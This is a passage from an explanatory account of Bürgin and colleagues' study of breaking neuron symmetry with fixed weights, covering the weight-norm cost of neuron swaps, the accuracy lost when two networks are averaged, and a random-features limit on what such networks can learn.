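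They measure how strongly a design ties each neuron to its role by how much a swap would increase the weight norm. Setting the fixed weights to zero removed the exact symmetry, but many swaps required almost no extra norm, and averaging two networks still failed. With large fixed weights, the outcome depended on the data. In networks with 64 hidden neurons, averaging two networks lowered the training accuracy by 46.4 percentage points when the inputs differed in 2 dimensions, 15.7 when they differed in 8 and 6.1 when they differed in 32. With few dimensions, the fixed parts of 64 neurons are bound to resemble one another, so some neurons remain nearly interchangeable. Each figure comes from only two pairs of networks, but the trend matches their theory.

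Bürgin and colleagues found a limitation that would affect test error, though measuring test error was not their aim. Large fixed weights dominate what each neuron computes, which gives it a stable role but leaves less for training to change. They prove that if the trained part is small enough, a ReLU network with one hidden layer stays close to a network with random features and can't approximate certain targets well. A design that removes symmetry more thoroughly therefore also restricts what the network can learn, so comparing its test error with a standard network's measures both effects at once.
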